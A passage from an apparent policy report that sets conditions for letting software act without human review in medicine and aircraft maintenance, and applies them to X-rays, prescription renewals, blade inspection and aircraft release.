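- Someone has measured the software against people on that same task, and checked the answers independently.
- The software refers a case to a person whenever it is unsure.
- People can reverse the decision before it does serious harm, or the possible harm is small.
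- A named organisation is liable and hasn't disclaimed that liability in its terms of service.
- The regulator has agreed, and can withdraw its agreement.

The fourth condition is looser than the reversibility test for writing to records, which requires someone to notice a wrong change before anyone acts on it. A patient may take the first tablet within an hour, so an AI prescription renewal would fail that test. The looser condition is reasonable when the likely harm is a skin rash, but not when the decision involves flecainide or a cracked blade.

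| Action without case-by-case review | Conditions it doesn't clearly meet today |
|---|---|
| Reporting some normal chest X-rays | Reversibility, because a patient with a missed finding may not return |
| Renewing a common blood pressure drug | Measured performance, settled liability |
| Hiding unflagged images of compressor blades | Measured performance, reversibility, regulator's consent |
| Closing an inspection task | Reversibility, named liability, regulator's consent |
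| Approving a drug specification | All but perhaps referral and named liability |
| Releasing an aircraft to service | All but perhaps referral and named liability |

Referral is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper, because a developer can always program the software to refer cases to a person. It protects people only if the software identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. ChestLink referred over 99% of abnormal X-rays, but Bhandari's classifier gave low ratings to incidents unlike those in its training data. Tests should therefore include cases outside the intended use to check whether the software refers them.

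### Releasing an aircraft

Software is a long way from meeting these conditions for a general release to service. The signer has to judge whether any known problem, in almost any part of the aircraft, endangers the flight. Software's performance at this would be very hard to measure because dangerous releases are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 releases is wrong, an airline would need about 30,000 releases without an error, and inspectors would have to independently confirm that each was correct. The airline can also reverse a wrong release only before take-off.

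European law is another obstacle because it requires the person who signs to have verified the work, even if the airline accepts liability for its software. Legislators could change this rule, and evidence from narrower uses might one day give them a reason to. A permanent ban would be hard to justify if software had outperformed certifying staff for years under independent checks. No such evidence exists yet, and a firm ban does little to reduce the assistant's usefulness because it can still prepare everything up to the signature.

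A very narrow release might meet the conditions sooner. When a mechanic replaces a reading light above a passenger seat, for example, a program could check the part number against an approved list, run an electrical test and refer any mismatch to certifying staff. The task is easy to define and test, and a faulty release would probably just leave a passenger without a reading light. But a mechanic still has to fit the light, so if that mechanic may also sign for the work, letting the program release it would save the airline only the few seconds that signing takes.
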